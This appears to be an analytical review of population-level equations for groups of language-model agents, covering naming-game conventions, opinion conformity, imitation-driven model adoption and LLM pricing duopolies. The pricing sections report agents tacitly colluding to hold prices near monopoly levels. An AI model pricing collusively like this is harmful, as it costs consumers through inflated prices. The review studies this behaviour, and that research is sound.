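The equation has a rest point where everyone's memory contains only A and another where it contains only B. These are exact rest points only if an agent with such a memory repeats the word with probability 1. Softmax never reaches 1, but if the scores differ by 10 and the temperature is 0.5, the other word has a probability of about two in a billion, so consensus can last a very long time.

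To test stability, suppose everyone says B and one agent slips and says A. Both agents in that encounter remember the mismatch for their next five encounters. If each says A with probability s in each of those encounters, the slip leads to about 10 × s further slips, so consensus on B is stable if s is below roughly 10%. This ignores that an agent may react more strongly to two mismatches than to one. Near consensus on A, the probability of saying B after a mismatch can be quite different, so both states can be stable, or only one, or neither.

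Flint and colleagues did the exact version of this calculation. They linearised the rate equation at each consensus state and computed the largest eigenvalue, the growth rate of the most persistent small deviation. Sorting their eigenvalues by sign gives these numbers of word pairs:

| Consensus states | GPT-4o | Phi-4 | QwQ-32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both stable | 11 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
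| One stable, one unstable | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Both unstable, or at least one eigenvalue near zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

If only one consensus state is stable, a large group will almost always end up in it. This would also explain why groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents in the earlier experiments by Flint Ashery and colleagues switched from an established word to the other one without outside influence.

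In most cases, however, both states are stable, and the outcome an observer sees depends on which basin of attraction the group starts in, as it did for the 100 stag hunters with rare mistakes. Every run starts with empty memories, so the deterministic trajectory always leads to the same word, which Flint and colleagues call the strong word. The weak word could still survive as an established convention. For "White" and "African" in GPT-4o groups, "African" is the strong word, but both eigenvalues are clearly negative. A large group that already agreed on "White" should therefore keep it after a small disturbance, even though a new group almost never settles on it.

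### From two agents to ten thousand

In a small group, a few early coincidences can move the agents into the other basin. Flint and colleagues counted a run as converged once at least 98% of the last 3N interactions were matches, where N is the number of agents. Small groups often converged within a few rounds, on either word. In larger groups, runs that ended on the weak word took longer on average than runs that ended on the strong one, and once groups were large enough, no runs ended on the weak word. For "White" and "African", the share of GPT-4o runs that reached the strong word rose from 0.626 to 0.720, 0.981 and 1.00 as the group grew.

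The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". Group size could also change which word the agents favoured. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", and groups favoured "gay" only when they had six or more agents.

A threshold of 10,000 suggests that the deterministic trajectory passes very close to the boundary between the basins of attraction. If agents choose their first words with equal probability, the share choosing one of them typically differs from 50% by 10 percentage points among 24 agents and by 0.5 points among 10,000. Later encounters add noise of a similar order. "Certain" here means that the simulations produced no exceptions. If both consensus states are stable, a finite group can still settle on the weak word, with a probability that should fall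 roughly exponentially as the group grows.

The threshold also depends on factors other than stability. For Llama with "short" and "tall", both consensus states are stable, yet two agents were enough to make the outcome certain. An evaluation of a single agent, or of one group of fixed size, could therefore miss a bias that appears only at the group size used in practice.

### Groups that never agree

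Large groups of Llama agents often failed to agree on one word when choosing between "less" and "more" or between "old" and "young". For "less" and "more", both consensus states are unstable, so a few slips grow until both words are in regular use again. Numerical solutions of the rate equation also end in a mixture. Smaller groups did converge, but a run stops as soon as it meets the convergence criterion, which for ten agents is only 30 matches in a row. That can happen by chance near an unstable state, and stopping there leaves it unknown whether the agreement would have lasted.

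For "old" and "young", one consensus state is unstable and the other has an eigenvalue of almost exactly zero, so the linear calculation can't determine whether the second state is stable. Llama has the same pattern for "husband" and "wife", and every Llama run with that pair reached consensus.

A few small groups of QwQ-32B also failed to agree on "husband" or "wife". Flint and colleagues attribute this to one unstable and one marginal consensus state, but their table of eigenvalues shows that pattern for Llama. For QwQ-32B, it shows one marginal and one weakly stable state. I would not count this case as a success for the equation, which describes large groups anyway.

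### Have the models read about this game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that conventions among language models emerge spontaneously. They described the game to 14 models and asked whether they recognized it. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful word. The agents may therefore be reproducing published results from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also note that the code for the original experiments trims an agent's list of words after a match, which by itself makes another match on the same word more likely.

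Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that the models they questioned answered as if the game had only two players. If every pair kept its first successful word, different pairs would keep different words and the group would never agree. They also found that a small committed minority could overturn an established convention, which should not happen if agents only followed a memorised rule to keep the winning word.

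The later model avoids the trimming problem because an agent's memory drops only its oldest encounter. The question of training data is harder to settle, but the rate equation gives the same prediction regardless of where the probabilities in the table came from. The answer matters more if we want to use these groups to learn about people. Knowledge of coordination games could help explain why agents agree at all, but it doesn't explain well why GPT-4o groups settle on "his" and Phi-4 groups on "her", since the theory favours neither word.

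### What made the prediction possible

The method relies on several features of this experiment:

- The weights are fixed. If the model kept training during the game, the table would go out of date.
- The memory is short. With ten encounters instead of five, there would be about 1.4 million possible memories.
- There are only two words. With ten words and five encounters, the number of memories would be about 10 billion.
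- All agents run the same model. A mixture of two models needs two tables and separate shares for each, which is manageable, but agents with individual prompts or private documents would each need their own table.
- The token probabilities are available, and the answer comes before any reasoning. If a model reasons first, the probability of its answer depends on the text it happens to write, so one would have to estimate it from many samples for each memory.

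Most practical systems lack at least one of these features. For example, an agent that reads long messages from other agents may never see the same prompt twice.

### Fitting a choice model instead

For such systems, Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, propose to sort agents into a few states and estimate how they move between them. In their main example, agents in a network answer a question together, and each answer is correct, wrong or "don't know". The probability κ(a→b) that an agent in state a moves to state b follows the softmax rule, with scores that come from a regression on observed behaviour. The scores can depend on the agent's current answer, its neighbours' answers and features of the text. Averaging over the situations that agents encounter gives an ODE for the share ρ(b) of agents in each state:

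dρ(b)/dt = Σ ρ(a) κ(a→b) − ρ(b), with the sum over the three states a

It has the same structure as the rate equation for the naming game, but with three states instead of 1,365. Using fewer states requires a stronger assumption, that the three shares are enough to predict the average transition.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that a large population governed by the fitted probabilities follows this ODE over any fixed time span. They also prove that the ODE has a single rest point that attracts every trajectory if two conditions hold. First, every transition must have a probability of at least ε, whatever the rest of the population does. Second, the transition probabilities must depend only weakly on the population shares. If the shares change by a total of d, the probabilities of moving to or staying in the three states may change by a total of at most L·d, where L is below 3ε.

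With ε = 0.05, for example, L must be below 0.15. If 10% of the population switches from wrong to correct answers, the shares change by 0.2 in total, and an agent's own probability of answering correctly may then rise by at most about 1.5 percentage points at the expense of one other answer. That is very little influence for agents meant to learn from one another. The condition also excludes populations that respond abruptly to incentives, as well as the naming game, where agents at consensus almost never change their word and the outcome depends on which of several basins of attraction the population enters. The theorem covers populations whose final state does not depend on their starting state. It is a result about the fitted model, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that it applies to the actual language models only if the approximation is accurate.

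The tests come from two related papers. In *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) simulated 100 agents running Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on five factual questions. At the start, 20% of the agents had helpful information, 30% misleading and 50% irrelevant. In each step, one agent saw a neighbour's answer and answered again. The researchers fitted the ODE to the first 150 interactions, or 1.5 per agent, and compared its trajectory with the observed share of correct answers.

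The average correlation over ten runs was 0.90 with the choice model and 0.93 with transition probabilities estimated directly from observed frequencies. The distance between predicted and observed distributions was slightly smaller with the choice model, at 0.039 against 0.044, but this difference is small compared with the variation between runs. So the ODE captured the trend, but the choice model did not clearly improve the forecast. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the predicted level is right.

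In the other test, the network itself changes. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, let agents of two types decide how much to communicate with each other, in tokens, extra rounds and reasoning effort. They tracked the share θ of all communication so far that went to or came from one type. If Δ is that type's share of the communication in step t + 1, the running share changes by

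θ(t+1) = θ(t) + [ Δ(t+1) − θ(t) ] / (t+1)

This is stochastic approximation with a learning rate of 1/(t+1). The agents themselves have no learning rate, but the steps shrink because each new conversation is a smaller part of the total.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy fitted a choice model that scores how well one agent's information matches another's needs, then used the ODE to predict 100 steps of network growth. The normalised mean squared error against the average of 50 simulations was about 10% for a mixture of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini and 13% for a mixture of Gemini-3.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

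Part of this feedback comes from the experiment's rules, not the language models. A central program picks the candidates for each conversation, and it picks a type more often if it has already communicated more. The convergence theorem assumes that the ODE has a unique stable rest point. Because the steps shrink, 100 rounds cover only about five units of ODE time, and the comparison uses averages over runs. Much longer runs from very different starting networks would better test whether they all end in the same place.

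## Language models under incentives and imitation

In the naming game, both words had the same payoff. Agents that trade or share resources face unequal payoffs, and whoever sets those payoffs needs to know how much changing them will shift the group's behavior. Researchers have used population equations to predict this. They have also used these equations to predict which language models spread as users copy one another, in settings where the models stay fixed.

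### A smooth law and the spread it needs

Suppose agents occupy positions on a line and their operator wants them at 0. Control pulls each agent back at a rate of γ times its distance from 0. The environment pays g more for every position further out, and agents that earn more gain weight in the group's average position, k̄. An agent at k gains weight at a rate g(k − k̄), which raises the average at a rate Vg, where V is the variance of the positions. Together,

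dk̄/dt = Vg − γk̄

so the group comes to rest at a distance Vg/γ from the target. With V = 6, g = 0.7 and γ = 6, that is 0.7 positions. Doubling γ halves the distance, so a little more control always buys a little more alignment.

This law comes from Qian's *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026). It takes V as given, but selection tends to reduce the variation among agents, so something has to keep them spread out. Qian then tested the law on Claude Opus 4.8 in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), after publicly committing to the predictions and pass marks. One condition was a variance of at least 5.31, a quarter of the variance of agents spread evenly over the available positions.

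Twenty agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. Position k paid g × (12 − |k − 12|), which rises from nothing at 0 to a peak of 12g at position 12. Position 0, the target, paid γ, and agents also got a bonus of 1 for sitting with neighbours. The prompt stated the payouts and the neighbours' positions, with the positions relabelled at random for each agent. Qian ran nine combinations of g and γ, eight times each, for 18 rounds, and measured the last 12. The average distance from the target was:

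| Payment at the target | Peak pays 3 | Peak pays 8.4 | Peak pays 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **2** | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| **6** | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| **18** | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

The variance stayed below 5.31 in all 72 runs, with a median of 0.00 and a maximum of 4.85. When the target had a higher reward than the peak, all 20 agents were at the target in every measured round. When the peak had the higher reward, they nearly always gathered at or near it. In the three combinations where the peak's reward was only somewhat higher (3 against 2, 8.4 against 6 and 24 against 18), one run in eight ended at the target instead.

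No combination met the conditions for the law to apply, so the result under the rules fixed in advance was "cannot answer". Two earlier attempts with a model of 1.5 billion parameters had also failed to produce a usable test. In one, noise hid the effect of the reward, and in the other, the agents stayed scattered almost evenly and did not respond to the payouts. Qian concludes that no tested population of language models has the persistent spread that the law assumes.

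This is one study by an independent researcher, with small groups and short runs, and its main result comes from a single model. The grid is also too coarse to show how sharp the switch is. It has no combination where the target's payoff is between 0.75 and 2 times the peak's, and the switch lies somewhere in that range.

### What the step rules out

The experiment is good evidence against using the smooth law for agents like these, but weaker evidence about incentives in general, because its payouts differ from those in the theory. In the equation, control pulls every agent toward position 0 in proportion to its distance, whereas in the experiment only position 0 earned the control bonus, so an agent gained nothing by moving from position 3 to position 2. The payouts therefore had two separate peaks, and an agent that can read the payout table will choose the higher one. If control had instead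 subtracted γk²/2 from each agent's payout, the best position would have been g/γ, which changes smoothly with g and γ even if all agents choose the same position.

Twenty agents who each compared 12g with γ independently would also produce a step. The better evidence for interaction is that identical payouts led to different outcomes. Let b be the total bonus for an agent whose neighbours all share its position. An agent that leaves the target alone for the peak gains 12g − γ and loses b, while one that moves alone in the other direction gains γ − 12g and loses b. Everyone staying at the target and everyone staying at the peak are therefore both stable if b is larger than the difference between the two payments. This difference was 1, 2.4 and 6 in the three combinations with mixed outcomes, so b would have to exceed 6, which is possible if the bonus of 1 applies to each neighbour.

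The starting conditions also appear to have mattered in individual runs. In all three combinations, the run that ended at the target had the same random seed, which had a 1 in 64 chance of happening by coincidence. The seed cannot control the language model's sampling, so it probably acted through the initial positions, neighbours or labels. When Qian raised γ from 6 to 6.5 in one of these combinations, the run with that seed ended at the peak. That run may have started close to the boundary between two basins of attraction, where a little sampling noise can change the outcome.

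Steps and dependence on the start are what a mean-field equation with two attractors predicts. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, fitted such an equation to nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. One agent at a time saw everyone else's opinion and stated its own, with no memory of earlier rounds. If m is the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, an agent chose the first with a probability close to ½(1 + tanh[c(m + h)]). Here c measures conformity and h the model's own bias. For a large group this gives

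dm/dt = tanh[c(m + h)] − m

which is the matching game for softmax learners again, with a bias added. For c up to 1 there is one rest point. Above 1 there are two stable ones if the bias is small enough, below 0.27 in size at c = 2, for example. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) and *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) put the critical value in the same place.

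De Marzo and colleagues tested the boundary on 20 opinion pairs per model, starting with 95% of the agents on the side the model disfavours. The boundary correctly separated the pairs where the group stayed on that side from those where it returned to the favoured one. They also added agents that never change their opinion and later removed them. For one pair, 35 of these agents permanently switched a group of 50. For another, which the equation places outside the region with two stable states, even 225 had only a temporary effect. The proportion of these agents needed to switch a group also followed the predictions on average.

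This equation produces both kinds of response. At c = 0.8 with no bias, a small change in h moves m by four times the change in h. At c = 2, once the group has settled on one side, a small change moves m by only a fifth of the change in h. A large enough change removes that rest point, and the group jumps to the other side. Qian writes that an intervention on such a population either crosses a boundary or does nothing measurable. That describes the measured positions well, but a change that doesn't move a settled group could still enlarge the target's basin of attraction or make the target harder to leave. Eight runs of 18 rounds each are too few to detect either effect.

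Qian also reports, as an exploratory observation, that cutting g by 0.5 moved all eight runs to the target, while raising γ by 0.5 moved none. This is weak evidence about which change works better, because cutting g lowers the peak's payout by 6, twelve times the change in γ.

Not all groups of language models have two attractors. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the models' built-in bias was much stronger than their influence on one another, and the groups changed gradually as the sampling temperature varied. Most of what looked like consensus came from agents following the same bias independently. One has to measure how the agents respond before choosing the equation, as with the extracted policy tables in the naming game.

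### Users who copy what pays

Evolutionary models can also describe a population whose language models never learn. Each user runs some model or strategy, compares results with another user, and sometimes switches. Under the usual imitation rule, a user who earns π meets a randomly chosen user who earns π′ and copies that user's choice with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(π′ − π)))

The selection strength β determines how much payoffs matter. At β = 0 users copy half the time regardless of payoffs, and at very large β they almost always copy a user who earns more and almost never copy one who earns less. If a share x of a large population uses one of two strategies, and that strategy earns Δ more than the other, x changes at a rate x(1 − x)·tanh(βΔ/2). For small βΔ, this is approximately the replicator equation at a slower speed. Mutation brings back strategies that have died out.

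The meaning of β depends on the units of payoff. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) notes that multiplying all payoffs by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by that constant. The two studies below both set β = 1, but one measures payoffs in game units from 0 to 40 and the other on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first, a payoff lead of 2 units gives a copying probability of 88%, while in the second the maximum lead of 1 gives only 73%.

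### Five models and a shared risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had models play a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool ends below a target of 120 units, all players lose their remaining units with probability p. Split equally, the target is 20 units per player. Contributing that much is best for the group if p is above one half, and contributing nothing is best if p is lower.

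The models hardly responded to the risk. Four of the five paid about the equal share at every positive p, and four also paid when p was zero. Differences in when they paid mattered more. Qwen3-235B typically paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so groups of six copies almost always missed the target. Grok 4.20 kept paying after its groups had reached the target.

To find out which model would spread, Huynh and colleagues measured payoffs for every pair of models and every split of the six seats at p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with ten games for each case. They then applied the imitation rule with mutations so rare that, as in α-Rank, the population nearly always uses a single model. In a population of N, a newcomer takes over with probability

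1 / (1 + Σ exp(−β[Δ(1) + … + Δ(j)])), with the sum over j from 1 to N − 1

where Δ(i) is its payoff advantage when i agents use it. α-Rank's formula is the special case of a constant advantage.

At p = 0.9, the long-run shares were:

| Model | Average payment per player | Own groups reaching the target | Share, 6 agents | Share, 30 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
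| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 23% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 70% | 29% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 2% | 47% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

(The payments are averages over p = 0.1 and 0.9, and the success rates cover all risk levels.)

A population of six agents plays as one group. All six face the same pool and the same risk, so an agent that pays less than the others earns more than they do, even if its low payment makes the group fail. At p = 0.9, one Qwen agent among five Gemini agents earns 9.52 on average, and the Gemini agents earn 9.16.

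With 30 agents in randomly drawn groups of six, most Gemini agents don't meet the Qwen agent. Those in all-Gemini groups earn 20, which raises the Gemini average to about 18.1, while the Qwen agent still earns 9.52. With only seven agents, each Gemini agent has a one-in-six chance of avoiding the Qwen agent, and the Gemini average is 11.0, which is still higher than the Qwen agent's earnings. This matches the full calculation, where the favoured model changes from Qwen to Gemini at seven agents for p = 0.9 and at eight for p = 0.5. At p = 0.1, where failure reduces earnings only slightly, Qwen remains favoured up to the largest population tested, 120 agents.

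The winners stayed the same at β = 10, in populations of 60 and 120, and in at least 93% of resamplings of the games. But at β = 0.1, no model had more than 34% in the population of six, and GPT-5.6 Luna narrowly led at the two higher risks. GPT-5.6 Luna also won the population of six at every risk when Qwen was removed, and the population of 30 at the two higher risks when Gemini was removed.

The prompt may matter even more. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average payment rose from 18.4 to 34.7 and its groups reached the target. They tested the mixed groups only with the original prompt, so the forecast of who wins depends on a last-round habit that a small change in wording can remove.

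### 512 users with coded strategies

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made larger groups practical in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* by calling the models only once per strategy. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. The prompt asked for either a collective attitude (with words such as "altruistic") or a selfish one. The models wrote 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, 9,216 in total.

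In the simulation, 512 users each choose a model and an attitude. In every generation they play four games of 20 rounds in random groups, compare total payoffs with a random other user, and copy that user's model and attitude by the imitation rule. The model and the attitude also each mutate with probability 0.25%. That makes two or three mutations per generation, so unlike in the collective-risk study, the population stays mixed. After 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs, the results were:

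| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest. In groups of 64, selfish strategies dominated all three games and welfare was low.

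A likely reason small groups help is that many of the programs use conditional strategies, contributing only if enough others did in the last round. Each player sees the choices of 3 others in a group of 4 but 63 others in a group of 64, so one player's choice has more influence in the small group. Contributors to the public good also get back less in larger groups, with half of each unit returned in a group of 4 and only 3% in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues instead suggest that small groups help because some consist entirely of collective users and do very well. That seems less likely, and it can't be the whole explanation, because in randomly drawn groups someone who always contributes to a public good still earns less on average than someone who never does. Playing 16 games per generation instead of four, which averages out lucky groupings, also left the share of collective users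 in the public goods game at 40%.

The results were more sensitive to selection strength. In the public goods game with groups of 64, the collective share was 23% at β = 0.25, 11% at β = 1 and 4% at β = 4. This suggests that imitation keeps removing collective users and mutation keeps bringing them back, so the 11% also depends on the assumed mutation rate. Large groups did badly at all three values of β. In the shared-resource game with groups of 4, however, raising β to 4 cut the collective share to 12% while welfare rose to 94%. Most users had switched to Gemini's selfish programs, which preserve the resource well in small groups. The attitude in the prompt therefore doesn't predict the outcome well unless the model is also known.

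### How users really choose

Both forecasts assume that users can see what others earn and choose an assistant based on payoffs in this one game. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out brand loyalty, switching costs and any preference unrelated to payoff. Real users also consider subscription prices and how well a model does their other work, and many use whatever their employer or software supplier has chosen. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* cites studies in which the rare-mutation model reproduced features of human experiments, but choosing how to play a laboratory game is different from choosing an assistant.

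The predicted outcome may also take too long to reach. Willis and colleagues say that they describe where imitation leads, not how long it takes. If users reconsidered their choice once a month and the population settled within 200 generations, settling would take almost 17 years. Providers replace their models much faster than that. Huynh and colleagues used newer Gemini and GPT models than Willis and colleagues did, even though the two studies appeared in the same year. Since removing one candidate can change the winner, adding one probably can too.

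Researchers could test some of these assumptions with records of which users switched, what they switched from and how well each option had served them. They could then estimate the selection strength and mutation rate instead of choosing them by convention. The records would also show whether users compare themselves with their own group or with the wider population. The calculation for seven agents suggests that this difference could change which model is favoured.

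## Language models setting prices

Unlike a language model that picks one of two words, one that sets prices can name any price, and it reads a long market history along with its own notes. Most experiments with such agents test whether prices end up high, but they also show how far five assumptions of the ODE method hold for language models: small steps, a fixed update rule, a state with few variables, noise of a known form, and identical agents.

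### GPT-4 in the duopoly

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026) puts GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues built for Q-learners. The Nash price is again 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent's prompt includes its cost, both sellers' prices over the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it wrote in the previous round, but not the demand formula.

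Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. Both prompts tell the agent to maximise long-run profit, and they differ in only a few lines. The first also tells the agent to avoid actions that undermine profitability. The second encourages risky experiments and mentions that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Over the last 50 rounds, agents with the second prompt charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the two benchmarks. Agents with the first prompt charged significantly more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to the monopoly profit. The remark about lower prices gave the agents no new information, because agents with the first prompt agreed with it when asked. In 12 more runs, Fish and colleagues changed the second prompt to tell agents to value early profits more than late ones. Impatience should make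 high prices harder to sustain, but the average price stayed at 1.69.

Other models show the same tendency, but its size depends on the model. In 21 runs with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, the average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tried both prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1. The average price was above the Nash price in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second.

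Fish and colleagues compare final prices with two static benchmarks and do not predict the path to those prices, so their results do not test the ODE method. But their data show how agents move from one price to the next, which a dynamical model would have to describe.

### Large steps and a fixed rule

The ODE method needs small steps, but LLM agents can change their prices abruptly. In a typical run from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025), one agent opened at 5.00 and then moved back and forth between 2.50 and 2.00. After round 76, both agents stayed within about a cent of 1.79.

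Agents that have settled can still react strongly to a single event. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied running markets and forced one seller in each copy to cut its price by 10% for one round. A GPT-5.2 rival matched the full cut in the next round. At a price of 1.80, that is a step of 0.18, or 40% of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices.

The small-step ODE doesn't apply when steps are large, but a discrete-time equation can replace it. Fish and colleagues estimated one by regressing each price on both sellers' previous prices. With the first prompt, the coefficients were 0.48 on the agent's own last price and 0.10 on its rival's. If both sellers' prices start 0.10 above their usual level, they are 0.059 above it after one round and 0.007 after five. With the second prompt, the coefficients were 0.28 and 0.02, so deviations fade faster.

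This equation describes how prices return to their usual level, but it cannot predict that level, because the regression fits a separate constant for each seller in each run. It also leaves most of the variation unexplained, with an R² of 0.21 for the first prompt and 0.08 for the second.

The coefficients on the rival's price are weak evidence of rewards and punishments, although Fish and colleagues interpret them as consistent with such behaviour. Tran and Yu found a coefficient of 0.21 for gpt-oss-20b even when it was told to care only about current profit. They also calculate that a seller who maximises current profit cuts its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit that a rival cuts, which is more than either coefficient in the GPT-4 data.

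The assumption of a fixed rule holds after the first 100 rounds, unless the provider replaces the model. The model's weights do not change during the experiment, but its history grows with every round until it covers 100 rounds, so the same price cut can mean something different in round 5 than in round 90. After that, each new round pushes out the oldest one, and the same rule turns every prompt into probabilities for the next price and the next notes. Fish and colleagues left the first 100 rounds out of their regression so that every agent had a history of equal length.

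### A state made of text

That fixed rule acts on a very large state. If prices lie between 1 and 2 and move in steps of a cent, the 200 prices in an agent's history can form about 10⁴⁰⁰ different sequences, not counting its notes. The naming game had 1,365 possible memories, few enough to measure the model's response to each.

The notes cannot simply be left out, because they affect prices. Fish and colleagues reset their markets to early rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both effects are under a tenth of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices, so one sentence moves the average price only a little, though individual responses may vary much more. (Fish and colleagues also erased the agent's earlier insights, so the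 effect does not come from the new sentence alone.)

Notes also affect whether the noise averages out. Suppose an agent happens to write in round 10 that it should never price below 1.80. That note pushes the price up in many successive rounds, so the errors don't cancel if we track only prices. The noise in later rounds can still average to zero if we include the note in the state.

An experimenter can measure the noise by saving a market, running the next round many times from the same state, and recording the average price and its spread. Tran and Yu's saved markets show how much of this randomness an experimenter can control. With identical prompts and random seeds, copies of models on their own servers gave the same answer in 94–98% of calls, while copies that used OpenAI's interface agreed in only 23–45%.

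Researchers can therefore measure step size and noise instead of relying on assumptions about them, at least near states they have sampled. They have not yet found a short list of variables that determines what a pricing agent does next. They could easily test a candidate list by taking pairs of saved markets that agree on every listed variable but differ in their text, and checking whether the next prices have the same distribution.

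A designer can also simplify the state from the start. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using a language model in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers and the Nash price is close to cost. In one, the agent receives the raw price history and sets a price every round. In the other, it receives a summary of its own results every 25 rounds and outputs a probability for each price on a grid. A program then draws the next 25 prices from those probabilities.

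In the second design, the noise is known exactly and behaviour stays constant for 25 rounds, much like that of the batch learners of Barfuss and colleagues. Two agents that stated probabilities under this design moved towards the Nash price, whereas two that named a price every round kept prices high. The designs differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference matters most.

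Bichler and colleagues constructed a simple rule to substitute for the agents that state probabilities. It keeps much of the previous distribution, adds weight to prices that recently earned well, avoids prices above the current range, and tries only a few slightly higher ones. The rule accounts for both the falling prices and the agents' success at undercutting slower learners. Keeping most of the old distribution works like a small learning rate, so this rule would be a good starting point for an ODE. A fitted rule would still have to predict markets that were not used to build it.

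High prices are hard to sustain in this market. Bichler and colleagues let seven standard learning algorithms play each other and themselves for ten million rounds. One of them, UCB, favors options it has tried too few times to judge. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price, as did 5 of the 7 with it. The median pair that learned only from its own profits took 600,000 rounds to get there, so an LLM agent has a long time to profit from such algorithms' slowness.

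### Sellers that differ

Keppo and colleagues tested which differences between sellers bring prices down. They used a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the same duopoly and ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. The prompt made an agent patient by giving it a discount factor of 0.95, or short-sighted by giving it a discount factor of 0.

| Sellers | Average price | Rounds until the run counted as converged |
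| --- | --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 195 |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 159 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 141 |
| Only one sees the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 151 |
| Patient agents with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 458 |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | Never |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner with a fixed strategy | 1.51 | Never |

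Differences in patience, information and type of algorithm lowered prices, while a difference in model size mainly delayed agreement. A run counted as converged once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. Two prices that rise or fall together also pass this test, so passing it does not show that the market reached a rest point.

The predictions in this study come from the theory of repeated games, which can show whether patient sellers could sustain a high price but not whether they will reach it. In Keppo and colleagues' model, no price above the Nash price is sustainable if even one seller has a discount factor of 0, yet the mixed pairs charged 1.62. In the run they describe, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60, although the most profitable reply to 1.65 is about 1.55. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change but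 not the price.

Prices also fell as more sellers entered, from 2.00 with three to 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five. Keppo and colleagues report these as 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level, but they use the Nash price for two sellers as the benchmark in every case. Under the same demand formula, the Nash price falls to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. That puts prices 46%, 23% and 15% above the Nash price, so even five sellers priced well above the competitive level. The price of 2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers, but it is also twice the cost, so a preference for round numbers would explain it equally well.

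*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, October 2026) mixed models from different companies. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds, each running its provider's cheapest model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek Flash). The agents had access to only the last 20 rounds and a note of up to 80 words. Lee ran 20 markets for each of 11 combinations. The Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

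In markets with a single model, Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, Gemini 72%, DeepSeek 24% and GPT none. GPT's profit was low because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away, not because of competition. Its prices also never settled. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep any market from settling, so a method that finds only rest points would miss the main feature of these markets.

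Mixing models did not lower profits overall. Based on their members' single-model markets, mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more profitable than expected, and those that included Claude were less profitable than expected. Only the market with one seller from each model was significantly less profitable than the average single-model market. Within mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept prices high and responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, so its rivals gained by charging a few cents less.

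Gemini's influence might come from its high opening price, which could place the market in a different basin of attraction, or from how Gemini responds later. The experiment cannot separate these two effects because each model chose its own opening price. Starting all four models from the same artificial price history would separate them.

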